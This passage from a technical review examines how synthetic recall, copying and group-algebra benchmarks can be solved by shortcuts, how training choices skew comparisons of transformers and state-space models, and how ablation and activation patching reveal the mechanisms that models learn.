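The share of queries the model can answer by copying grows with the context, from about 45% at 50 facts to about 90% at 200. A rough calculation gives similar numbers. A ten-element group has 100 possible facts, so if the generator draws them uniformly, the queried fact has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of being among 50 earlier facts and an 87% chance of being among 200. Accuracy on random sequences of 200 facts would therefore mostly measure copying.

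Removing the queries whose answers can be copied makes the test much harder, but it still doesn't isolate associativity, because identity recognition and cancellation together solve 67.8% of the remaining queries.

### Why the order matters

If the example above also contained "ep=a", commutative copying and cancellation would both find the answer, and whichever ran first would get the credit. The order can change the shares a great deal. When the generator draws facts uniformly, a reversed fact is as likely to appear as an exact one, so running commutative copying first should give it about 68% and leave about 12% for verbatim copying.

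The shares also depend on what counts as solving a sequence. The published program for commutative copying checks that the reversed fact appears, but not that its answer is right for the query. In the triangle's dihedral group, swapping two different elements changes their product 60% of the time, so the 12.1% figure probably overstates how often copying the reversed answer would work.

The printed program for identity recognition has a bug. It makes one list of facts like "xe=x" and another of facts like "ex=x", but the line that combines them drops the second list whenever the context contains any facts. The paper refers readers to a separate optimized version, so the bug may not have affected the results. Still, audit programs are worth testing on a few sequences solved by hand.

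Coverage can also understate a shortcut's score. Todd and colleagues count cancellation only when it leaves a single candidate, but a guess between two candidates is still right half the time. They suggest that undiscovered mechanisms may explain the gap of two to three points between the programs and the model. Educated guessing could also explain it, especially since the gap on sequences without copying is mainly in short contexts.

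We also can't estimate the second column of the table from the first. Copying leaves 20% of random sequences unsolved, and cancellation solves about 14% of those, compared with 39.1% when copying is removed at every length. This is probably because the remaining random sequences are mostly short, and short contexts rarely contain enough facts to rule out every wrong answer.

### Scores on the five targeted sets

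Coverage describes the dataset, not the model. To test the model, Todd and colleagues built a separate set of sequences for each strategy, containing the facts that the strategy needs. All except the verbatim set exclude exact duplicates of the query, and the last three also exclude reversed facts. A four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer scored as follows on 400 sequences from each set:

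| Targeted set | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

These sets should also be checked for shortcuts. On the identity set, the answer is always one of the query's two tokens, so a model that picks one at random scores about 50% without knowing which is the identity. During training, the model reached about 50% this way before it learned to copy. Although the associativity set excludes duplicate and reversed facts, cancellation may still narrow down the answer in some sequences. The score of about 60% is therefore weak evidence that the model chains facts together.

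Several strategies can give the same answer, so a strategy's high coverage doesn't show that the model uses it. If the context contains both "dp=p" and "dc=c", the model can answer "dp=" by copying the first fact or by recognising from the second that d is the identity. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a model with perfect accuracy on a commutative group always gives the same answer for ab and ba, even if it is just a look-up table.

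Two models can also have the same overall accuracy but different abilities. In a comparison of model sizes, transformers with four and eight layers both scored 99.4% on sequences without copying, but the four-layer model scored 85.9% on associativity and the eight-layer model scored 51.6%. The four-layer model had the same design as the main one, so the associativity score seems to vary between runs as well.

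One attention head in the last layer is responsible for most of the model's copying. When Todd and colleagues transferred this head's activations from a sequence with a duplicate fact to one with nothing to copy (an interchange intervention), the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. For commutative copying, the same head had an effect of 0.48.

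This head promotes the reversed answer whether or not it is valid. On dihedral groups, its top token was right only 32.5% of the time when the context contained the reversed fact, but 97% of the time it was the token the head attended to most. Other parts of the model presumably have to correct the head's errors.

### Making the strategies disagree

Conflict test sets contain sequences on which two strategies give different answers. In the algebra task, a designer can add a duplicate of the queried fact with a wrong answer, so that copying gives a different answer from applying the group's rules. When Todd and colleagues added a wrong duplicate beside a correct one, the copying head attended to both and raised the scores of both answers. False facts that made one of the query's tokens look like the identity typically led the model to answer with a query token, which was wrong.

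Accuracy on a conflict set does not show which wrong answers the model gives. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) therefore also reports a "shortcut rate", the share of test sequences on which the model gives the shortcut's answer. Its training data contain a planted signal that always agrees with the right answer, and the test data break that link. If accuracy falls but the shortcut rate stays low, the model is failing for some other reason.

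Sometimes an audit shows that two strategies never disagree in training. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built such a case deliberately. Their documents consist of statements that assign values to attributes, as in "the car's colour is red". One attribute gets the same value several times and then a new value once, and the model has to give the latest value. Before training, they ran seven rules on 1,500 documents from each of 25 settings:

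| Rule | Share of right answers across settings |
|---|---|
| Latest value of the queried attribute | 100% |
| Rarest value of the queried attribute | 100% |
| Value from the last update to any attribute | 4–90% |
| Value at the best fixed position | 7–35% |
| Most common value of the queried attribute | 0–31% |
| First value of the queried attribute | 0% |
| Last value before the query | 0% |

Answering with the last update to any attribute scores very differently across settings, so each setting needs its own audit. The score for always copying from the same position also depends on the layout. Every statement has four tokens, so if the answer is equally likely to be one, two or three statements back, the best fixed position is right a third of the time. In the two settings of this kind that Liao and Liang examined closely, accuracy stayed within 2% of that ceiling before the model learned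 to match attributes. A plateau at a score from the audit is a useful clue to what a model is doing, though other strategies could produce the same score.

All 75 models, three for each setting, ended with at least 99.9% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't show whether they predicted the latest value or the rarest. To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang kept one copy of the old value and changed the other copies to the new value. The latest value stayed the same, but the old value was now the rarest. They measured how often this edit moved the model's prediction toward the old value. As a check, they made a similar edit to an attribute that wasn't queried, and it had almost no effect.

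In one setting, the edit moved the prediction toward the old value in 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7% of documents across three runs that differed only in random seed. The training data never favoured one rule over the other, so runs could differ in how much they relied on each. A conflict test on a single model therefore gives little evidence about what models generally learn from the dataset.

Testing too early can also give the wrong answer. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before the model learned to match attributes pointed strongly against the rarity rule, even though the model wasn't yet using either rule. In one run, the test result changed direction about 7,000 steps after the model had learned to match, while its accuracy stayed at 100%.

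### Practical controls

Some simpler controls don't need a program for every strategy. The examples below vary the recall sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, whose answer is 3.

| Control | Change | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A 9 C 1 F 2 D 3 C → 1 | Stored pairs, or use of the values without their keys |
| Absent match | A 2 E 3 F 9 D 1 C → no match | Stored pairs and default guesses |
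| Conflicting cues | A 2 C 3 F 9 C 1 C → 3 or 1 | Which cue the model follows |
| Changed positions | C 3 A 2 F 9 D 1 C → 3 | Copying from a fixed position |
| New symbols | A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 K → 3, where K was never a key in training | Matching that works only for familiar keys |
| Longer sequences | Eight pairs instead of four | Reliance on familiar lengths, or limited memory |
| Weak model | One-layer transformer trained on the original data | Shortcuts that nobody wrote a program for |

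**Shuffled labels.** Shuffling labels is a more useful control when the labels are fixed or follow a rule. If the task already draws new pairs for every sequence, shuffling only produces another ordinary sequence. Todd and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing groups with magmas, whose operations need not follow any rules. When the model could not copy the answer, it scored close to zero, apparently worse than guessing. It was probably ruling out answers that had already appeared, which is valid in a group but not in a magma. They also tested quasigroups, where cancellation is valid but associativity need not hold. The model scored at most 50% overall but up to 100% when cancellation left a single answer, which is good evidence that its cancellation strategy works without the other group rules.

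If a model has always seen a match in training, a context without one has no defined answer, so the model's probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. If it strongly prefers one value across many such contexts, it has probably stored that value or learned a default. Sanford and colleagues define the induction task with a "no match" output, which makes these contexts easy to score. The audit then needs a baseline program that always gives this output.

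*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the context and stored knowledge from conflicts between examples in the same context. The sequence in the table contains the second kind.

When a test changes positions, keeping the total length the same ensures that an unfamiliar length can't cause the errors. Kawata and colleagues did this in their trigger task by moving only the first trigger, then counted how often the model copied from the midpoint, where the answer would have been in training. They also counted copies from the answer's position in the shortest training sequences, which would be another sign of a positional rule. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* instead gives each block of tokens a random positional offset, as if the blocks were spread across a much longer context.

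If a model fails on a token that never appeared in training, the failure is weak evidence about its matching mechanism, because the token's vector is untrained. It is better to test a familiar token in a new role. Todd and colleagues, for instance, never let one of their 16 tokens stand for the identity in training, so they could later test it in that role.

In the algebra task, longer sequences let a model answer more queries by copying, which raises the overall score even though accuracy on the cancellation set falls from 97% at 50 facts to 76% at 200. A designer should therefore repeat the audit at each length and compare scores within each type of query.

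**Weak model.** The score of a one-layer transformer roughly shows how well a model can do without the two-head circuit. This doesn't work if the input already contains what the first layer would have to compute, as it does for the one-layer model of Kawata and colleagues.

Weak models can also expose shortcuts in the test sets. When Todd and colleagues reduced their model's vectors from 1,024 to 128 dimensions, the model scored only 9.4% on verbatim copying but 62.5% on identity recognition. It had probably learned to do little more than answer with one of the query's two tokens.

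A shortcut that a weak model finds may matter only early in a stronger model's training. In the two-layer transformers studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output helped lower the loss early on, perhaps by using stored associations between tokens. By the end of training, removing that contribution reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

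## Training choices and fair comparison of architectures

Even when a dataset passes every check for shortcuts, its scores can rank architectures wrongly, because they also depend on how researchers train the models. The clearest examples come from comparisons of transformers with alternatives such as state-space models on recall and copying tasks.

### Learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto used over 3,000 training runs to test how it affects multi-query recall and copying. Their recall tests ranged from 4 pairs in 64 tokens to 64 pairs in 512 tokens. They trained each model for 50 passes over 100,000 sequences, with three random seeds per setting.

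Two-layer attention models solved the recall task at a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates but did well at a few, some of which fell between the values that Arora and colleagues had tried in *Zoology*. With a finer search, Mamba solved recall on sequences much longer than its width, which it had seemed unable to do in the coarser search. Mamba also succeeded at copying only within a narrow range of learning rates.

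Okpekpe and Orvieto report the best accuracy from each search, which favours models whose results vary a lot. But this bias can't explain a jump from near-zero to near-perfect accuracy.

DeltaNet, a recurrent model that overwrites old values, was about as robust as attention, while Mamba2 was only slightly more stable than Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto hypothesize that this difference arises because Mamba's state decays at every step, which weakens the training signal from distant tokens.

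### Width and depth

One-layer attention failed at recall at every width from 64 to 2,048. It got about one pair right per sequence. Okpekpe and Orvieto interpret this as a sign of limited memory, but copying a random value from the context would give the same result. Mamba solved 16 pairs in 256 tokens with one layer of width 64, while Hyena needed a width of 1,024.

Adding a second layer let attention solve every setting, even at the smallest width, and further layers brought no improvement. So on this task, the finding that transformers benefit from depth refers to the step from one layer to two.

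On the copying task, the shape of the model mattered more than its number of parameters:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

Total state size can't explain the last two rows. If every channel has the same amount of state, the wider model has about 30% less state in total than the deeper one, though more in each layer.

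In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos and colleagues matched a 12-layer transformer with a Mamba of 24 layers and width 1,024. A Mamba of the same shape scored 16% here. Their retrieval tasks are different, so a wider Mamba might not have done better on them, but it would have been a useful comparison.

### Optimisation or capacity

Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. The evidence for this is good for Mamba on this recall task. Storing 64 values from a vocabulary of 8,192 takes 832 bits, and one Mamba layer of width 64 normally has a state of 2,048 numbers, so a simple lack of space is unlikely to have caused the earlier failures. Better learning rates fixed many of them.

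The correction to *Zoology* itself is smaller because the paper didn't include Mamba, whose earlier results came from a blog post. A finer search improved the scores of Hyena, which was in the paper, but a sizable gap remained at small widths. Tuning also can't remove the memory limit of any fixed-size state.

An architecture that trains well only within a narrow range of learning rates is at a disadvantage, because few people can afford to train a large model many times. Comparing architectures at one default setting measures how easily they train, but it is weak evidence about their capacity.

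### Baselines that stopped too early

*HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) introduced several state-space models with interpretable memories. One of them scored 100% on associative recall, while the transformers, LSTMs and S4D models (a simplified S4) scored between 32% and 34%. The paper describes these baselines as failing completely, but they had trained for only 4,000 steps on 2,450 sequences, each with five key–value pairs and one query, and the learning-rate search covered three values.

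Follow-up experiments in the appendix give a very different picture of the two-layer transformer:

| Change to the two-layer transformer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4% |
| Position embeddings and ten times the data | 32.7% |
| Position embeddings and ten times the parameters | 98.9% |
| Position embeddings and twice the steps | 99.7% |
| Ten times the parameters and data, twice the steps, no position embeddings | 31.2% |

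The original transformer lacked position embeddings and also needed either more training or more parameters. Ten times as much data didn't help within 4,000 steps.

The paper calls 33% the chance level, but guessing among the 12 possible values would score only 8.3%. The baselines had more likely learned the shortcut of always copying the latest value. Suppose keys and values are drawn independently from 12 tokens each, and the query repeats one of the five earlier keys at random. The latest pair then contains the queried key 27% of the time, and otherwise its value is right one time in 12, so copying it would score 33%.

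S4D stayed near 33% even with ten times the parameters, ten times the data and twice the steps. Goffinet and colleagues suggest that models of this kind may be unable to bind arbitrary pairs. That seems doubtful, because Gonon and colleagues trained an eight-layer S4 for 20,000 steps and it learned to retrieve Gaussian vectors fairly accurately.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from a fixed training budget. Models were trained to recall 16 pairs, with 30 passes over 50,000 sequences. The transformer reached 100% accuracy by the twelfth pass, and Mamba reached 97.8% by the last. The paper concludes that Mamba lacks "random-access binding", or retrieving stored items by content. But a model that retrieved only 15 of the 16 pairs would score about 94%, so Mamba had nearly solved the task. The paper lists learning rates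 for its other tasks but not for recall, so it's hard to judge whether better tuning would have closed the gap.

Stopping training early can also favour state-space models. In one *Retrievit* task, a model sees 200 tokens and has to output the position of a queried token. State-space models began to improve after about 2 million examples, while the transformer learned almost nothing for 7 million and then solved the task abruptly. The state-space models still hadn't reached 95% accuracy after 20 million. A benchmark that stopped training at 5 million examples would have ranked the state-space models above the transformer.

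### Position encoding

That transformer used rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Without it, the transformer needed about 12 million examples instead of 7 million. On the other *Retrievit* task, which requires retrieving the tokens that follow a query, a transformer without position encoding learned as slowly as the state-space models.

When Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested models on sequences up to ten times longer than those in training, the transformer without position encoding did better than the one with RoPE, and about as well as Mamba2 when the query came last. A benchmark that tests both learning speed and performance on longer sequences should therefore include both of these transformers. Position encoding seems to matter less for recurrent and convolutional models. Okpekpe and Orvieto added three kinds of position encoding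 to Mamba, Hyena, RWKV and H3, and the scores hardly changed.

### Which answers count in the loss

The number of training steps means little unless we also know how many answers each step trains. Each sequence in *HiPPO Zoo* has 12 positions, but only the last requires retrieval, and the target for the other 11 is zero. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight questions per sequence in *Direct access attention*. With 64 sequences per step, their 30,000 steps included about 15 million questions.

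Averaging the loss over easy or impossible answers can also make training curves misleading. In *Retrievit*, the loss on the position task covers the answer and an end marker that never changes. An untrained model's loss on the answer is 5.3 nats. Once the model learns to predict the marker, the average falls to 2.65, even if it has learned nothing about the answer. In ten-dimensional linear regression, the first few predictions in a sequence can't be exact. If the loss covers all 120 predictions, even the best possible model's average loss is nearly 5% of the loss from always answering zero. It is better to plot the accuracy or error on the final answer separately.

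### Parameters, compute or state size

*Direct access attention* compares a new memory mechanism with standard attention and several alternatives. The mechanism computes a binary address for each key, stores the value there, and looks up the query's address directly. The models have one layer and don't need a previous-token head, because each position receives the previous token as well as the current one.

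The dataset has good controls. Every trial has new pairs, drawn from 512 tokens. The same key can come up in two questions, which rules out answering by elimination, a shortcut that would score 34% with eight pairs. The number of pairs rises from 8 to 512:

| Model | 32 pairs | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 512 pairs | Numbers stored at 512 pairs | Operations per token at 512 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
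| Standard attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Linear attention | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 34.0% | 8,448 | 16,896 |
| State-space model | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8,448 | 54,912 |
| Direct access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.9 million | 1,694 |

The operation counts cover only the attention or state-space part of generating a token. The three attention-style models have equal numbers of parameters, and the state-space model has 9% fewer in the corresponding part. Only linear attention and the state-space model have equal state sizes. Direct access uses by far the fewest operations per generated token, but it needs the most memory, storing about 340 times as much as either of those two models and more than standard attention does at 512 pairs. It also takes the longest to train, at 848 minutes for 512 pairs compared with 54 for standard attention.

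Linear attention's gradual decline looks like a capacity limit, but the state-space model's sudden collapse to 0.2% at 64 pairs does not. A model that could store only half the pairs would still score about 50%, and picking one of the 64 values at random would score 1.6%. Guessing from the entire vocabulary would give 0.2%, so the state-space model had apparently learned nothing useful. Tripling its state raised accuracy at 64 pairs to 61.3%, but accuracy was again at chance with 128 pairs.

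Dennis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of an explicit operation for binding keys to values. Poor optimisation seems at least as likely, because the main comparison used one learning rate and one seed. Some versions of their own mechanism failed similarly until they changed the training. One went from 0.4% to 100% accuracy when they penalised large weights more strongly. Another went from 2.4% to 100% with three times as many training steps, although its accuracy was only 76.4% after conversion to direct lookup. The only remedy they report for the state-space model is the larger state. They also call DeltaNet the most important baseline missing from their comparison.

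Models with equal parameters and compute can differ greatly in memory. When Dennis and colleagues divided 24 address bits differently among eight heads, accuracy with 64 pairs rose from 48.5% to 100%. The memory table became 16 times larger, but the number of parameters and the operations per token stayed the same. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also gave all their models roughly equal parameters and compute, and quadrupling Mamba's state per channel made it learn faster while adding only about 4% to its parameters.

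### Training on several tasks at once

Some training plateaus become much shorter when a model learns other tasks at the same time. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on combinations of six function-learning tasks with ten-dimensional inputs. Each task is a family of functions, such as all linear functions, so adding a task is different from adding more weight vectors to a regression task. They kept the total batch size fixed, so each task in a mixture of six supplied only a sixth of the sequences.

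The table shows the average number of steps before the model left the plateau on three of the tasks:

| Tasks trained together | Parity of two bits | Linear regression | Quadratic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000,000 | 35,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 13,800 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 4,800 | 5,100 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 2,400 |

When trained on the mixture of six tasks, the transformer left the linear regression plateau after about a nineteenth as many steps as when trained on linear regression alone. Only a sixth of the sequences in the mixture were linear regression, so it needed less than a hundredth as many examples of that task.

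Kim and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model gives the best answer it can for each task without using the examples in the context. They suggest that the tasks share some structure that a model learns faster from a mixture. Mamba and Hyena also learned faster with mixtures. RegBench, the random-automaton benchmark, was an exception, because mixing it with other tasks shortened their plateaus but not its own.

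A million steps without progress on parity didn't mean the transformer couldn't learn it. Training on a mixture of tasks can help a model get past such a plateau, but the score then also reflects how well the architecture transfers what it learns between tasks. A fair comparison should use the same mixture for every architecture and also report results on each task alone.

### What to report

The recall and retrieval studies above used very different training procedures:

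| Study | Training sequences | Learning rates per model | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okpekpe and Orvieto | 100,000, repeated 50 times | Fine grid | 3 |
| Goffinet and colleagues | 2,450, for 4,000 steps | 3 | Not given |
| Agarwal and colleagues (recall) | 50,000, repeated 30 times | Not given | Not given |
| Dennis and colleagues (main comparison) | 1.9 million, all new | 1 | 1 |
| Pantazopoulos and colleagues | Up to 20 million | 3 | 3 |

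At a minimum, a comparison of architectures should report:

- **Results for every seed.** When Dennis and colleagues repeated one setting with three seeds, converting the trained model to direct lookup cost 5, 8 and 15 percentage points of accuracy.
- **The full range of each search, with the score at every learning rate.** If the best rate is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it.
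- **Training curves for every architecture.** A curve that is still rising shows that training stopped too soon. A flat one is harder to interpret, as the long plateaus on parity and position retrieval show.
- **Failed runs and attempts to rescue them.** Each architecture should get a similar amount of tuning, including the one the researchers designed themselves.
- **Scores as difficulty increases, until each model breaks.** Standard attention solved every recall setting in *Direct access attention*, as did the two-layer version in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments. These tests can show where other models fail, but not how much harder the task could get before attention fails too.

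## Identifying the mechanism a trained model uses

Since accuracy can't separate mechanisms that give the same answers, researchers use four other kinds of evidence to find out what a model has learned:

| Evidence | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | Measure how much attention a head puts on the expected position | The pattern is present |
| Ablation | Disable a head or another component | Performance depends on the component |
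| Interchange intervention | Replace one activation with its value from another input | The activation carries information that matters for the answer |
| Clamping | Hold part of the computation at its ideal value throughout training | The rest of the circuit can form once this part works |

### Attention scores

The previous-token and induction scores show where a head looks, but not what it copies. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues give an example. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Each sequence contained two Omniglot characters with random labels, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to predict its label, as in A 0 B 1 A → 0. The trained model was right 99.99% of the time.

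Three of the first-layer heads were previous-token heads. When Singh and colleagues disabled the other five but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%. The induction scores would have looked normal, because the second-layer heads still attended to the right labels. The five disabled heads evidently helped prepare the labels for copying.

A model can also solve a task without the expected attention pattern. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied strings of nested brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". The expected pattern is to attend to the last bracket that is still open. They proved that a two-layer transformer can instead spread its attention evenly over the whole string, provided that the contributions of matching brackets cancel out, so that only the open brackets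 affect the result. Models that they trained in the ordinary way reached at least 97% accuracy, typically without the expected pattern.

### Ablation and redundant heads

All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' model behaved to some extent like induction heads. Disabling any one of the seven weaker heads hardly changed accuracy, and disabling the strongest still left it at about 98%. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that none of the heads matters much.

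Singh and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping one second-layer head and disabling the other seven. The strongest head scored 98% by itself, and another scored 75%. Heads with higher induction scores generally did better. The seven weaker heads can therefore together replace the strongest one, which is why disabling it has so little effect.

Previous-token heads were redundant too. Disabling them one at a time suggested that only one of the three was important, but keeping only one head in each layer revealed working connections from all three. Some previous-token heads fed several induction heads, and some induction heads could take input from several previous-token heads.

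Some backup components do nothing until the main ones fail, so even keeping one component at a time may not reveal their role. To find them, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the effect of ablating each component before and after removing the main heads, then look for components whose effect grows. Such backups are common in language models, although *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that they compensate only partly.

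The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Common choices are zero, the average over a dataset, and the output for another input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that these remove different amounts of the signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the false version. Setting it to 4 removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 pushes it far below its usual value for false statements, so the model may do worse than if it only lacked the information.

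### Restoring one position at a time

Interchange interventions can show what information a component carries and at which position. Many papers call them activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using the two terms as synonyms.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues used them to compare architectures on associative recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. They trained two-layer models of five widths on about 100,000 sequences and chose the best learning rate for each. The procedure is easier to follow on the short sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the answer is 3:

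1. Run the model on the original sequence and save its activations.
2. Corrupt the queried key, for example by changing the sequence to A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C. The query now has no match.
3. Run the model on the corrupted sequence, but restore the original activation at one position between the first and second layers.
4. Measure the probability that the model gives to 3.

If restoring the value position (the 3 after the corrupted key) brings the answer back, the first layer must have stored information about C there, as it does in the two-head circuit. If restoring the query position (the final C) brings it back, the first layer had already retrieved the answer. If restoring the key position brings it back, the second layer still had to link the key to its value.

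The table shows the average probability of the right answer for models of width 256:

| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

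Restoring the value position fully recovers the accuracy of attention and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention. For Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, only restoring the query position helps. When the key is corrupted, no model does much better than guessing among the values in the context.

One-layer models support this reading. Mamba did even better with one layer (96% accuracy) than with two, whereas attention needs two.

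The mechanism can still vary within an architecture. In the Mamba model of width 32, restoring the key position raised the probability from 3% to 71%, close to the original 74%, so this model retrieved the answer in its second layer. A result from one trained model is therefore weak evidence about its architecture.

### Short convolutions in Mamba

These interventions show that Mamba usually retrieves the answer in its first layer, but not how. Each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, normally four tokens wide, before the state-space component. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained Mamba with narrower convolutions, it learned recall with a width of two or more, but failed with a width of one or without the convolution. Two is the smallest width that includes the previous token, so the convolution seems to do the job of a previous-token head.

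To check this, they restored the convolution's output at single positions. Ten Mamba models had learned the task well enough to examine. In nine, the first-layer convolution carried information about one key to the position of the next, from C to F in the example. The convolution at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the model can store C and 3 together at that point. The tenth model carried the information to the value's position, in its second layer.

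A convolution of width two can't reach from F back to C, so a model with that width has to link them differently. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simplified one-layer Mamba does it. The convolution pairs each token with its predecessor, so it combines C and 3 at the position of the 3. The state-space component stores the pair and retrieves it when C appears again.

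This is hard to confirm from individual weight matrices, because many different sets of weights perform the same computation. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the matrices together to find their combined effect on tokens. As expected, the trained model compared the current token with each stored token's predecessor and output the stored token whose predecessor matched. They also recovered the key–value pairs from the context by projecting the model's state back onto the vocabulary. Without the convolution, the model failed completely. Their simplified model has no gating or nonlinearities, so these results are only indirect evidence about ordinary Mamba.

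Arora, Rathi and colleagues initially described Mamba's method as "direct retrieval", in contrast to induction. After looking inside the layer, they concluded that Mamba also performs a form of induction, because it first moves information about the key to a later position and then uses it for retrieval. This is reasonable if induction means any mechanism with those two stages, but Mamba's mechanism still differs from the two-head circuit because both stages usually take place in one layer and neither uses attention. The first interventions did not reveal the similarity because restoring activations between layers can't distinguish separate steps within a layer.

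It is less certain whether Mamba strictly needs the convolution. Ablating a component of a trained model tests whether that model uses it, while removing the component before training tests whether a model can learn without it under a particular training procedure. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) cite Okpekpe and Orvieto's work as evidence that better learning rates can recover much of Mamba's recall without the convolution.

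In Boesch and Wee's own experiments with 32 pairs and small one-layer models, adding a convolution raised gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 52% to 98% and Mamba-2's from 15% to 59%. With a better learning rate and no convolution, gated DeltaNet reached 87%, but Mamba-2 reached only 17%. So the convolution mostly made learning easier for gated DeltaNet. It may be more essential for Mamba-2, but Boesch and Wee used their own implementation, which trains less well than the official one.

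### Associative Treecall

Associative Treecall is Arora, Rathi and colleagues' grammar-based version of recall. Each sequence comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with strings of other symbols. The last symbol that a rule produces is the parent of the others, and the model has to name the parent (the value) of a queried symbol (the key). The distance between key and value varies, so a convolution can't pair them by distance alone.

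For example, suppose one rule produces b T a and another replaces T with c d. The result is

b c d a

Here *a* is the parent of *b* and *d*, and *d* is the parent of *c*. If the query is *b*, the answer is three places to its right, but if the query is *c*, the answer is the next symbol. If a symbol occurs more than once, the query refers to its last occurrence. A parent with many children would be the answer more often, so the designers sampled its children less often as queries.

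Attention and Based again stored information about the key at the value's position. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture at every width. Even without convolutions, a Mamba of width 256 gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. Restoring the value position recovered most of this model's performance, so it had learned a two-layer mechanism similar to attention's.

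Without convolutions, Mamba could learn the grammar task but not ordinary recall. The varying distance between key and value may explain this difference, but the grammar task also had only 20 symbols instead of 8,192, and its models trained for twice as many passes over the data. Testing ordinary recall with 20 symbols and the same amount of training would help separate these explanations.

The grammar also makes memorisation useful again, because it generates every sequence and makes some query–answer pairs more likely than others. With 20 symbols, there are at most 400 such pairs. Even with the key corrupted, models assigned the right answer a probability well above zero.

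To measure how much memorising pairs matters, Arora, Rathi and colleagues kept 20% of the possible query–answer pairs out of training. At width 256, the attention model scored 95.6% on pairs seen in training and 68.1% on held-out pairs. It had therefore learned to use the context, but its score on the training pairs overstated how well. Generating a new grammar for every sequence, as RegBench does with automata, would prevent models from memorising pairs but would probably make the task much harder.

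Changing the question can create an even easier shortcut. When the models had to name a symbol's rightmost sibling instead of its parent, nearly all of them scored above 80%. The grammar rule often determines the sibling, and sometimes the answer is the queried symbol itself.

### What interchange interventions can miss

Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer. To test whether the activation is necessary, researchers put the corrupted activation into an otherwise normal run. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call these tests denoising and noising, respectively. If two positions hold copies of the same information, restoring either one can recover the answer, although neither is necessary.

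If the model needs information from two positions at once, restoring either one alone may do nothing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for idealised cases that changing one component at a time can miss such interactions. They recommend changing both together, though the interaction turned out to be small for a well-known pair of heads in GPT-2. If restoring any single position in a recall task fails to recover the answer, it makes sense to restore pairs.

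An intervention can also create activations that never occur naturally. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), these activations can trigger computations the model doesn't normally use, and the result can still appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

Replacing only part of a vector carries a risk of this kind. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that changing a single direction in a vector can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) counters that this also happens in standard interchange interventions and isn't a problem.

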